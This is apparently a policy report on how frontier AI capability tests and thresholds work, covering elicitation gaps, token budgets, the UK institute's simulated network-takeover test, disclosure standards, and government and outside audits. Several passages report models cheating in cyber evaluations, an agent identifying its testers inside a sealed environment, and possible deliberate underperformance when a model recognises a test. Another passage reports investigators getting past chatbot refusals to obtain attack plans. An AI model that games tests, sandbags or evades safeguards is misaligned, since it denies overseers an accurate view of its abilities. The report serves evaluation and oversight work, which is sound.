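perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Perplexity has no pass or fail, so it should keep distinguishing between models after they have solved every puzzle in an ordinary benchmark. It would also be useful for limits on how fast models improve, which are among the five principles in the outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

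Perplexity depends on how a company divides the text, though. Suppose two companies' models each give a sentence the same probability, 1 in 4,096. If the first company divides the sentence into six pieces, its model's perplexity is the sixth root of 4,096, which is 4. If the second divides it into four, its model's perplexity is 8. The first model looks twice as good, even though both predicted the sentence equally well. A standard could fix this particular problem by scoring every model per character on the same secret text.

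InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts the objections that laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

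Perplexity also measures general ability and is a poor guide to any particular danger. Two models could predict text equally well even if one company had trained its model for months on hacking exercises. OpenAI has not proposed a value for the first threshold. It suggests that going beyond that threshold should depend on how well people can monitor a model, since its models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. A regulator might reasonably use perplexity to decide when to look more closely, but could not use it to decide whether to warn software makers or DNA-synthesis firms.

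### What an agreed threshold would have to specify

For two agencies to apply a threshold in the same way, it must specify a threat, a user, a task, an elicitation effort and a pass mark. The table uses the lower threshold for biological weapons, where the companies are closest to agreement, and shows what their wording leaves open. The answers in the last column are invented.

| Element | What the companies' wording leaves open | An answer that a regulator could write |
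|---|---|---|
| Threat | OpenAI refers to known threats, Anthropic to weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | A known pathogen that could plausibly kill more than 50 people |
| User | Both mention a basic technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example | Science graduates with no training in microbiology |
| Task | OpenAI's wording covers creating the threat, Anthropic's also covers using it | Four laboratory procedures with harmless organisms that stand in for making and spreading the pathogen |
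| Elicitation effort | Neither threshold sets a minimum | Refusals switched off, the developer's best tools, and two weeks for testers to improve the prompts |
| Pass mark | "Significantly" for Anthropic, "meaningful" for OpenAI | People with the model succeed at least twice as often as people with 2021 tools |

Each choice affects the others. If users have more training, more of them will succeed without the model, which makes it harder for the model to double their success rate. The same model may cross a line in two months of testing that it would not cross in two weeks, so a line means little unless it also specifies the testing effort.

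The pass mark also determines how many people the trial needs. Suppose 10% of people complete the procedures with 2021 tools and 20% with the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the conventional statistical test, the agency would need about 200 people in each group. Anthropic's published trial had 8 to 10 per group, which is enough to reliably detect only a much larger rise, roughly from 10% to 60%. A regulator that set the pass mark at "twice as often" would have to find about 400 volunteers for each model it tested, or accept a less demanding standard of proof.

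## What a negative result shows

Even if governments agreed on a threshold, most of the results they received would fall below it. A negative result, in which the dangerous ability did not appear, can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart raised this problem in 2024 as one of their assumptions. Testers have since measured how much of a model's ability a test can miss, which helps show when an official can rely on a negative result.

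### Why a score is a lower bound

Barnett and Thiergart accept that a success shows a real ability. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompts, tools and computing power the testers gave it, and someone else might do better with the same model. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the model can do when someone draws out its abilities better. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare testing a model with little computing power to examining a human expert under severe time pressure.

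Testers also need to check a model's successes. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer without doing the task scores above its real ability, so testers have to remove those successes before they can treat the remaining score as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

### Where the gap comes from

| Source of the gap | How it hides an ability |
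|---|---|
| Prompts | The model answers at once, although it would have succeeded if the testers had asked it to plan |
| Tools | The model lacks something an attacker would have, such as a running copy of the target |
| Computing budget | The test stops while the model is still making progress |
| Number of attempts | The model succeeds only sometimes, and the testers try too few times |
| Refusals | The model declines the task, and the testers count a failure |
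| Later improvement | After the test, someone builds better software around the same model or spends more on running it |

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists the usual ways to improve prompts and tools. Testers can ask a model to split a task into steps, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies criticise each other's work. They can also put the model in a scaffold, software that guides it through repeated rounds of work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have. Anthropic's policy once required a sixfold margin. Poor elicitation would have used up most of that margin at the low end of the range and exceeded it about threefold at the high end.

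Better tools have helped in most of the tests that compared them. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises a December 2025 finding that better access to tools consistently raised scores on the institute's cyber tests. The choice of tool also matters. The security firm XBOW had ten experts test Claude Mythos Preview, and according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the model did worse without access to a running system than without the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. A developer that gave the model only source code, which is easier to arrange, would have underestimated the model.

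Testers who make too few attempts can miss an ability the model has. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, a tester who runs it once will miss the ability 70% of the time, and one who runs it five times will miss it 17% of the time. Even ten failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 26%. An attacker with a 26% success rate would succeed at least once in ten attempts 95% of the time, unless the failed attempts alerted someone.

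Refusals are easy to overlook because a pass rate counts them as ordinary failures. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports both refusals and faults in how models used their tools, based on a review of 6,390 records of test runs. Refusals can change whether a model crosses a warning line. Under the invented rule for cyberattacks described earlier, a model crossed the line by solving 69 of 200 tasks. If a model refused 30 tasks and solved 60 of the other 170, it would score 30%, well below the line. If it had solved the refused tasks at the same rate, it would have solved about 71 in total and crossed the line.

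Testers can fix all of these problems before they publish, but they can't test with tools that nobody has built yet. A criminal who uses a model a year after its release may have a better scaffold than the testers had and may pay less for the same computing power. Results can also differ between careful testers working at the same time. When several countries' institutes tested agents together in 2025, AISI noted that earlier exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

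### How much a small computing budget hides

Of these sources, testers have measured the computing budget most thoroughly, usually in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Until late 2025 a larger budget seldom changed a result much, because models lost track of long tasks and stopped making progress. That has changed in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

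AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. A regulator with a warning line at 20% would act after the second test but not the first. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling in this example adds about 5.4 points. Another doubling, to 100 million tokens, would raise the success rate to about 35%, but it would use as many additional tokens as the entire 50-million-token test.

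The cost is still modest. With the limit at 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. According to McFadyen and colleagues, AISI's suite has 71 hacking tasks. AISI makes five attempts at each, so the full suite takes 355 attempts and costs about $3,550. For a model that cost five times as much to run, the total would be about $18,000. AISI expects tests to become more expensive as tasks get longer, but a developer that spent a great deal on training a model can't reasonably say it couldn't afford this test.

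How much a negative result shows also depends on the attacker's budget. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt and a 30% success rate, a success costs about $33. This measure is very high when the budget is too small for any attempt to work. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once extra tokens only prolong failing attempts. Testers worried about criminals who watch their spending could stop near the lowest point. But a government planning an intrusion might spend far more, so a negative result at that budget would be weak evidence about state attackers.

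Low token limits also hide a model's ability to do long tasks more than its ability to do short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in summer 2026, compared the tokens that models needed with the time a skilled person would take on 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. Models used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on tasks that take an hour, and billions on tasks that take a week. A test with a fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that officials worry about most.

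Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the institute's estimate of the strongest models' time horizon (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time) from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite in May took an expert 12 hours. The estimate for another recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, which is almost as large a relative increase and well within the range of the tasks.

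A forecaster who used only the capped scores would also underestimate how fast models improve. For models released in the preceding year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three, so a safety margin based on the capped scores would be too narrow.

These findings have exceptions. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest hacking tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, so task length is only loosely related to the tokens needed for the newest models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it solved the last one on every attempt once the testers removed the limit, so its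 failures under the limit were false negatives.

Extra computing seems to help most where a model can check its own work. An attacker's model can quickly test whether an exploit works, but a person following a model's advice on growing a pathogen may not know for weeks whether it worked, so extra tokens might add less in biology. That is only a guess from the medical questions, which do not test laboratory work.

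METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures models' abilities, sensibly suggests that a score is enough on its own if spending more barely changes it, but that the metric has to account for spending if the score changes a lot. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a score can also stop rising because the test had a time limit or allowed too few steps. A score that stays flat as spending rises is therefore good evidence of a missing ability only if nothing else was limiting the model.

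A negative result for the newest model also does not show that older models would fail the same task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so an official may still have to worry about an older model when a new one fails.

### The UK's simulated network attack

The best-documented example of an elicitation gap is a test called "The Last Ones". AISI built a simulated corporate network, gave models access to it and asked them to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The test counts completed steps, so a model can get credit for partial progress.

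| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete attacks with up to 100 million tokens | Complete attacks with less than 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | None |

The last column could have badly misled a regulator. With a limit of 10 million tokens, which the institute used for some older models, every model would have failed to finish, including the one that later succeeded 6 times out of 10. The regulator would have seen the same "not found" for a model that could take over the network and for one that could not.

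The count of completed steps would have been more useful. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The Decoder describes the institute's chart of steps against tokens, in which older models such as GPT-4o level off early and the newest climb steeply after 1 million tokens. A developer that reported such a curve would have given officials some warning even if it had tested with a small token budget, because the curve would still have been rising when the test ended. Mythos Preview's curve was still rising at 100 million tokens, so its result of 3 of 10 was also a lower bound.

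By May the institute had a newer version of the same model. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training, and this one had probably been trained further. It finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs, but ten runs is a small sample. If both versions had the same true chance of success, luck would produce a gap this large in the newer version's favour about 18% of the time.

The newer version's 3 successes in 10 runs on "Cooling Tower" are more convincing, because the earlier version had never completed that attack. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network before it reached the industrial controls. AISI warned that this failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A power company reassured by the April result would have had to reconsider by May.

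According to The Decoder, Anthropic's partners also received the newer version. The public April result therefore described a weaker version than the one they could use by then, although both had the same name. A law that requires new tests only when a company launches a product under a new name would miss such improvements. AISI said more generally that later versions of a model can meaningfully change estimates of what the strongest systems can do.

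The simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model loses nothing by setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A bank with a good security team could reasonably worry less than the 6 out of 10 suggests. AISI plans to add active defenders, partly because its current networks will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models.

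### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform worse than it could. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its own research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. This is evidence that an agent can find out who is testing it, but not that it would then perform differently.

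A larger testing budget would not solve the problem of deliberate underperformance and could make it worse, because the model would have more time to study its surroundings. For officials, deliberate underperformance has the same effect as weak elicitation, making a test less likely to catch an ability the model has. But weak elicitation leaves signs that testers know how to look for, such as a performance curve that is still rising.

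### When a negative result can change a decision

How much a negative result helps an official depends on how often the test detects the ability in models that have it. The numbers in the following example are all invented.

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. They could use a strong test that detects the ability 90% of the time or a weak one that detects it 40% of the time. Both tests give a false positive for 10% of models that lack the ability, for example because a model cheated.

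In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 200 have the ability and 800 don't. The strong test misses 20 of the 200 and correctly clears 720 of the 800. Of its 740 negative results, 20 are wrong, so a model with a negative result still has a 2.7% chance of having the ability. The weak test misses 120 and clears the same 720, so a model with a negative result has a 14.3% chance.

| Test | Chance of the ability before the test | After a negative result | After a positive result |
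|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, detects 90% | 20% | 2.7% | 69% |
| Weak, detects 40% | 20% | 14.3% | 50% |

To decide what to do, the officials need to compare two mistakes. Let *C* be the cost of acting needlessly and *L* the loss from failing to act when the model is dangerous. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, then acting carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the action is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Not acting carries an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Acting is better when

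*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

This is the earlier break-even probability in a different form. In the example of a two-month block, *C* is the $1 billion cost of the block. Failing to block a dangerous model loses $10 billion but saves that $1 billion, so *L* is $9 billion. The break-even probability is therefore 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, as before.

At that threshold, the weak test is useless because neither result would change the officials' decision. They would block the model before the test, when they see a 20% chance of danger, and they would still block it after a negative result, which lowers the chance only to 14.3%. A positive result would also lead them to block it. The strong test could change their decision, because a negative result lowers the chance to 2.7%, and they would then allow the release.

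Now suppose officials would need five months to discover a mistaken block. The block costs $2.5 billion, *L* is $7.5 billion, or three times *C*, and the line rises to 25%. Without a test, officials would allow the release, since 20% is below the line. A negative result from the weak test would not change that decision, but a positive one would raise the probability to 50%, and they would block the model. The weak test, useless at the 10% line, is now worth running, though only for its positive results.

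A test can change a decision only if the line falls between the two probabilities that the test can produce. For the weak test, that means a line between 14.3% and 50%. To work out how good a test would have to be, let *q* be the probability before the test, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms. The probability after a negative result is

*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)].

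With the numbers above, a negative result brings the probability below 10% only if the test detects the ability more than 60% of the time. Milder responses are justified at lower probabilities, so ruling them out takes a better test. If officials would warn hospitals at a probability of 2%, the test would have to detect the ability about 93% of the time before a negative result could justify not warning them. Even the strong test falls just short of that. If they would send the developer a letter at 0.1%, the test would have to detect the ability more than 99.6% of the time to justify not sending it. Officials could therefore have good reason to allow a release after a negative result and still have reason to keep asking questions.

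Officials can't always make up for a weak test by repeating it, because the misses often share a cause. If the misses were independent, two negative results would leave a 10% probability that the model has the ability, and three would leave about 7%. But a hundred runs of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens each would all have failed, so the last 99 would have added almost no evidence.

If a report leaves out the test's strength, officials should assume the test was weak. Suppose they instead treated a strong test and a weak one as equally likely. A negative result would then leave a probability of about 9% that the model is dangerous, just below the 10% line, and they would allow the release. A developer that knew this would have a reason to run the weak test and not disclose its strength, because a dangerous model would pass the weak test 60% of the time and the strong test only 10% of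 the time. Assuming the test was weak puts the probability back at 14.3%. If officials make this policy clear in advance, developers that ran a strong test have a reason to show it.

### What a report must state about elicitation

AISI published its latest guidance for developers, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, on 12 October 2026. It sets out the technical practices that AISI thinks developers most urgently need. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the guidance as a response to gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models.

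AISI's own testing practice gives a more specific idea of what a good report on elicitation would contain. The institute tests models at several budgets and reports how their success changes with the budget. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when more computing stops bringing harder tasks within a model's reach, as AISI explains. McFadyen and colleagues add that testers should compare different generations of models at the same budgets, especially where safety or policy depends on the result. Whoever checks these statements, an official would need the following before counting a negative result as evidence of safety:

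- **The version tested.** The report should identify the checkpoint and say whether the public or any partner has a newer one.
- **Refusals.** The developer should say which protections it had switched off, and how many attempts still ended in a refusal.
- **Tools and effort.** Officials need to know what the model could use, and how long the testers spent improving prompts and scaffolds.
- **The computing limit.** The report should give scores at several limits and say whether they were still rising at the highest.
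- **Attempts.** It should say how many times the model tried each task and how the testers counted a success.
- **The detection rate.** The developer should show that the test catches the ability in a model known to have it.
- **An expiry condition.** The report should say which changes, such as a new checkpoint or a much cheaper way to run the model, would make the result out of date.

Some testers already publish their limits on tokens, steps, cost and time, though AISI found that the practice was not yet consistent. The detection rate would probably be the hardest item to supply, and the calculation depends on it most. Laboratories solve a similar problem with a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test is meant to detect. If the test misses it, nobody trusts the test's negative results. An AI developer could similarly run its test on an older model known to have the ability.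 Anyone who had tried The Last Ones on Mythos Preview with 10 million tokens would have seen that the limit was too low.

This example of a usable negative result again uses invented numbers. A developer gave the final version of its model 20 attempts at a simulated network attack, with refusals switched off and up to 200 million tokens per attempt. The model never finished the attack and made no further progress after 60 million tokens. An earlier model, known to be capable of the attack, finished it in 12 of 20 attempts with the same tools. An official could conclude that the new model's true success rate is probably below 14%, and that the test would almost certainly have caught a model as capable as the earlier one. The result would not show what the model could do with better tools next year, so the official would want another test when those tools appeared.

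There is no such control for novel biological weapons, because no model is known to be able to replace the rare experts who could help make them. Developers could use people as the control instead. The top feasibility score of 3 out of 10 in Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 is reassuring if leading specialists would score 8 on the same task, but much less so if they would score 4.

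## Whether outsiders can check a reported result

Even if a developer supplied all those details about elicitation, an official would still have only the developer's word for them. Officials can check some things by reading the published page closely. To check the rest, someone outside the company needs access to the model, the test or the company's records.

### What a reader can check from the page

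An official can check whether a system card's numbers agree with each other and with its conclusion. From Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery results, for example, anyone can work out that Claude Mythos 5.2 missed little more than half as many known flaws as Claude Opus 5.5. An official can also compare the conclusion with the company's own safety framework, or check whether a worrying test from the last card is missing from this one. All of this can be done without the company's cooperation. But reading the card can't confirm that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the flaws, or that Anthropic didn't run the test several times and pick a result.

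Outsiders could in principle repeat some tests. The software flaws used in CVE Rediscovery are public, so a laboratory with an unprotected copy of the model could test it on a similar set. OpenAI's Bio-Probe is harder to repeat because it relies on private results, which keep models from memorising the answers but are also unavailable to other testers.

Most published scores lack details that a second tester would need to check them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of these records, 96.5% lacked at least one basic test setting, such as the token limit. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same test, the outside groups gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. The token limit alone decided whether Mythos Preview could finish "The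 Last Ones", so a score reported without its token limit is hard to interpret.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Honest testers can get different scores by using different prompts, so a disagreement doesn't prove that either was wrong. The collection covers benchmarks of every kind, and developers may document their tests for dangerous abilities better or worse than the rest. Still, an official with a score from only one source shouldn't assume that a second tester would have found the same.

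Some developers have published very little to check. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison found that three of the seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm. The December 2025 edition added Alibaba, and the same three companies were still well ahead of the others.

### What the STREAM standard requires

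In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks, which a model takes on its own. Developers can use it as a template, and readers can use it to grade a system card. A test with human graders and a human comparison group has to satisfy 23 criteria in six groups.

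| Part of the report | What the developer should state | How this changes the reading of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test concerns, the results that would show or exclude it, and a sample question with an answer | A reader learns whether 40% was supposed to be alarming |
| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed | Lucky guesses or a faulty grader can move a score by many points |
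| Elicitation | The exact model version, the protections active during the test, and the techniques for drawing out ability | A low score may come from refusals or weak prompts |
| Performance | Average or best results, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | A reader can tell a typical result from a lucky one |
| Human comparison | Who the people were, how the developer recruited and motivated them, and how their test differed; or why there were none, and what replaces them | "Above expert level" depends on which experts, and on how hard they tried |
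| Interpretation | The conclusion and its evidence, what would have disproved it, forecasts, the time allowed for review, and notable disagreements | A reader can compare the verdict with a rule that the company wrote in advance |

The type of question affects a model's score, which is easy to overlook. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest will score 40%. If it had to write out its answers, it would score about 20%. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, an outside benchmark, it replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues think such changes can improve a test, provided the developer documents them. Without that documentation, someone who compared o3's score with earlier models' multiple-choice scores would underestimate o3. Ryan, in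 *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports a similar warning from Anthropic that even the arrangement of the answer options can change a result.

Open-ended answers need a grader, and developers often use another AI model. If that grader rejects one correct answer in five and never accepts a wrong one, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly would score 48%, below a warning line of 50%. A developer would notice this error if it compared the automatic grader with human experts.

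Questions about interpretation are the hardest for a developer to answer, because the answers limit what it can say later. A company should state before the test which result would change its mind, so that outsiders can compare its conclusions with that statement, because after the test it can usually find a reason why a high score is not so worrying.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a sample question about making a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave these out, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. The reader then has to trust the independent body instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if that body has the access it needs and is free to object.

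STREAM also covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could answer all 23 questions about a badly chosen test, or answer them falsely. But an auditor or a former employee can contradict a specific false answer much more easily than a vague one.

### STREAM applied to a test of Claude Mythos 5.2

Most of STREAM's questions also apply to Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2, in which people worked with the model on two research scenarios. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for tests without human participants but included some preliminary guidance on studies that have them.

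Anthropic's reporting makes clear to an official which danger the result is about, because the exercise bears on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic also cites evidence for its verdict, including the top feasibility score of 3 out of 10. The highest score is the right one to report for a reassuring claim, since an average of 3 could hide a submission that scored 9.

The reporting does a poor job of explaining what would have disproved the conclusion, as thezvi complained. If the graders' estimate of 15 working days without the model rose again in the same proportion as it did after Opus 5.5, it would reach about 27 days. An outsider can't tell whether that would change Anthropic's verdict, or whether any number of days would while the feasibility scores stayed low.

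Agreement among graders matters because the 15 days are an opinion. If half of the graders said 5 days and half said 25, the average would still be 15, but their estimates would imply a speed-up of either 2.5 or 12.5 times, not about seven. An official should ask for the individual estimates.

In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 people said they needed the model to finish in time. If those 16 were a random sample of similar researchers, the share who would say the same could be anywhere from about 57% to 93%. They were also guessing about themselves, and there was no control group to check their guesses. STREAM allows a developer to omit a human comparison group if the developer explains why and offers another point of comparison. The graders' estimate provides that comparison, but it is weak until someone checks a few of the estimates by having people do the work unaided.

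An official who worked through these questions could follow Anthropic's argument and would know which three or four facts to request. This helps a regulator that can demand answers, such as the European Commission. A regulator without that power would have to find someone with access.

### What the US government's testers can check

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has access to models that readers of system cards lack. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the Center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Its staff can work in classified settings and bring in testers from other agencies.

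With that access, the Center could repeat a developer's test, vary the prompts and token limit, and say whether the published score holds up. It could also provide the independent statements that STREAM calls for when details are too dangerous to publish.

But the public has stopped hearing from it. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that in June 2026 White House officials, including Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, told the Center to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the president's June executive order on AI security. The story cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said that White House officials had made the Center take down the May announcement and that it was still testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman praised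 Cairncross's work and described the president's AI agenda as an effort across the whole government.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the Center's reports had stopped. The Center was still silent in November, when the Associated Press reported that it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. OpenAI, whose models the Center tests, wanted the government to give the Center more money and responsibility.

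Even before June, companies were free to ignore the Center's findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute, but none found by the Center. The Center may have found nothing new or passed on its findings privately, and an outsider cannot tell which. The British institute also has more than three times the Center's staff.

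The Center's work can still help federal officials who receive its findings directly, but a state attorney general, a hospital or a foreign regulator can rely only on the developer's page.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested four of the most widely used AI platforms in spring 2026. It needed nobody's permission and did not tell the companies. It released the results on 18 November. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* names the platforms as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

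Investigators gave two of the platforms, chosen at random, a scenario about an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and gave the other two a scenario about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid (MeriTalk, 2026). All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past these safeguards every time. In less than 12 hours, each platform produced information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO then checked what it safely could through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. It did not publish its prompts or methods, or say which platform had produced which plan.

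These tests checked safeguards under realistic conditions, because the developers didn't know when testers were coming and so couldn't watch the testers' accounts more closely. GAO also has no product to sell, so it has less reason than a company to skew the result in either direction. But readers have to take GAO's word for what the platforms produced, much as they have to take a developer's.

Anthropic objected that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance, had captured a single point in time, and had no basis for comparing platforms. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with all of this. The results therefore can't be used to rank the platforms, because with one test each, safeguards that fail one time in ten and safeguards that fail nine times in ten could both have failed. The objection is much weaker against the main finding, that someone determined could get this information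 from each of the four products, because a single success with each product is enough to show that.

A high refusal rate is also weaker protection than it may seem. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), one of the companies reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. By its count, about a third of the responses were harmless answers, a third were refusals, and the rest steered the user towards something less dangerous. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had still obtained what they were after. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts gets through.

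Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured what people could do without a model, and this objection is harder to answer. GAO says the platforms turned existing information into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months, but it had no control group to support that claim of uplift. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from. An official could use the result to question the companies about their safeguards, but it would be weak grounds for judging how much the products have increased the danger.

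All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI tried the prompts behind three unsatisfactory responses on the newer GPT-6 Astra and said the model refused them. Outsiders can't confirm this because GAO kept the prompts secret, but GAO could check by running the tests again. If it repeated them every few months, Congress would learn whether safeguards were improving, which one round of four tests can't show.

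GAO made no recommendations because it had examined private products, not a government programme. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who asked for the investigation, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. She plans an early hearing on AI risks and told FedScoop that she would look into requiring more rigorous testing.

### What outside auditors will check

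In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to outside review under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page document with four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board.

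Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since set deadlines to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Because the auditor deadline comes a month earlier, some auditors may at first have to judge a company by standards it is still writing.

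Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single way of testing. Two auditors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same safeguards, much as two companies place the same model on different sides of a threshold. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, which may make their methods more alike but leaves the audited companies in charge of the criteria.

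The auditors' job is to check whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work, which is closer to testing safeguards than to checking reported capabilities. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI's monitoring catches suspicious requests without checking whether GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the Chrome test was right. If governments want to rely on capability results, someone has to give auditors the job of checking those results too.

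State laws may do more. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state. A regulator could use that register to see who is working as an auditor, but not how good their work is. Federal licensing could address quality. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have the Center license and oversee organisations that audit models. According to Transformer, developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

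A useful audit of a test result also needs records that developers seldom hand over. In an example Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press, an AI agent books a flight but makes a serious mistake on the way, and a tester who looks only at the final booking may count it as a success. Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar problem, as the UK institute found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. With only the scores, an auditor would miss both problems, but could find them with the full logs, an unprotected copy of the model and the test tasks.

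The earlier example of a strong and a weak test shows how an audit could change a decision. Suppose the developer reports a negative result from the strong test, but officials think there is a 30% chance that it ran the weak one instead. The chance of danger is then about 6.5%, below the 10% line for blocking the release, so they allow it. An auditor who examined the logs would find the weak test about a third of the time. In those cases the chance of danger would be 14.3%, and the officials would block the release.

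### Whether auditors can replace a government review

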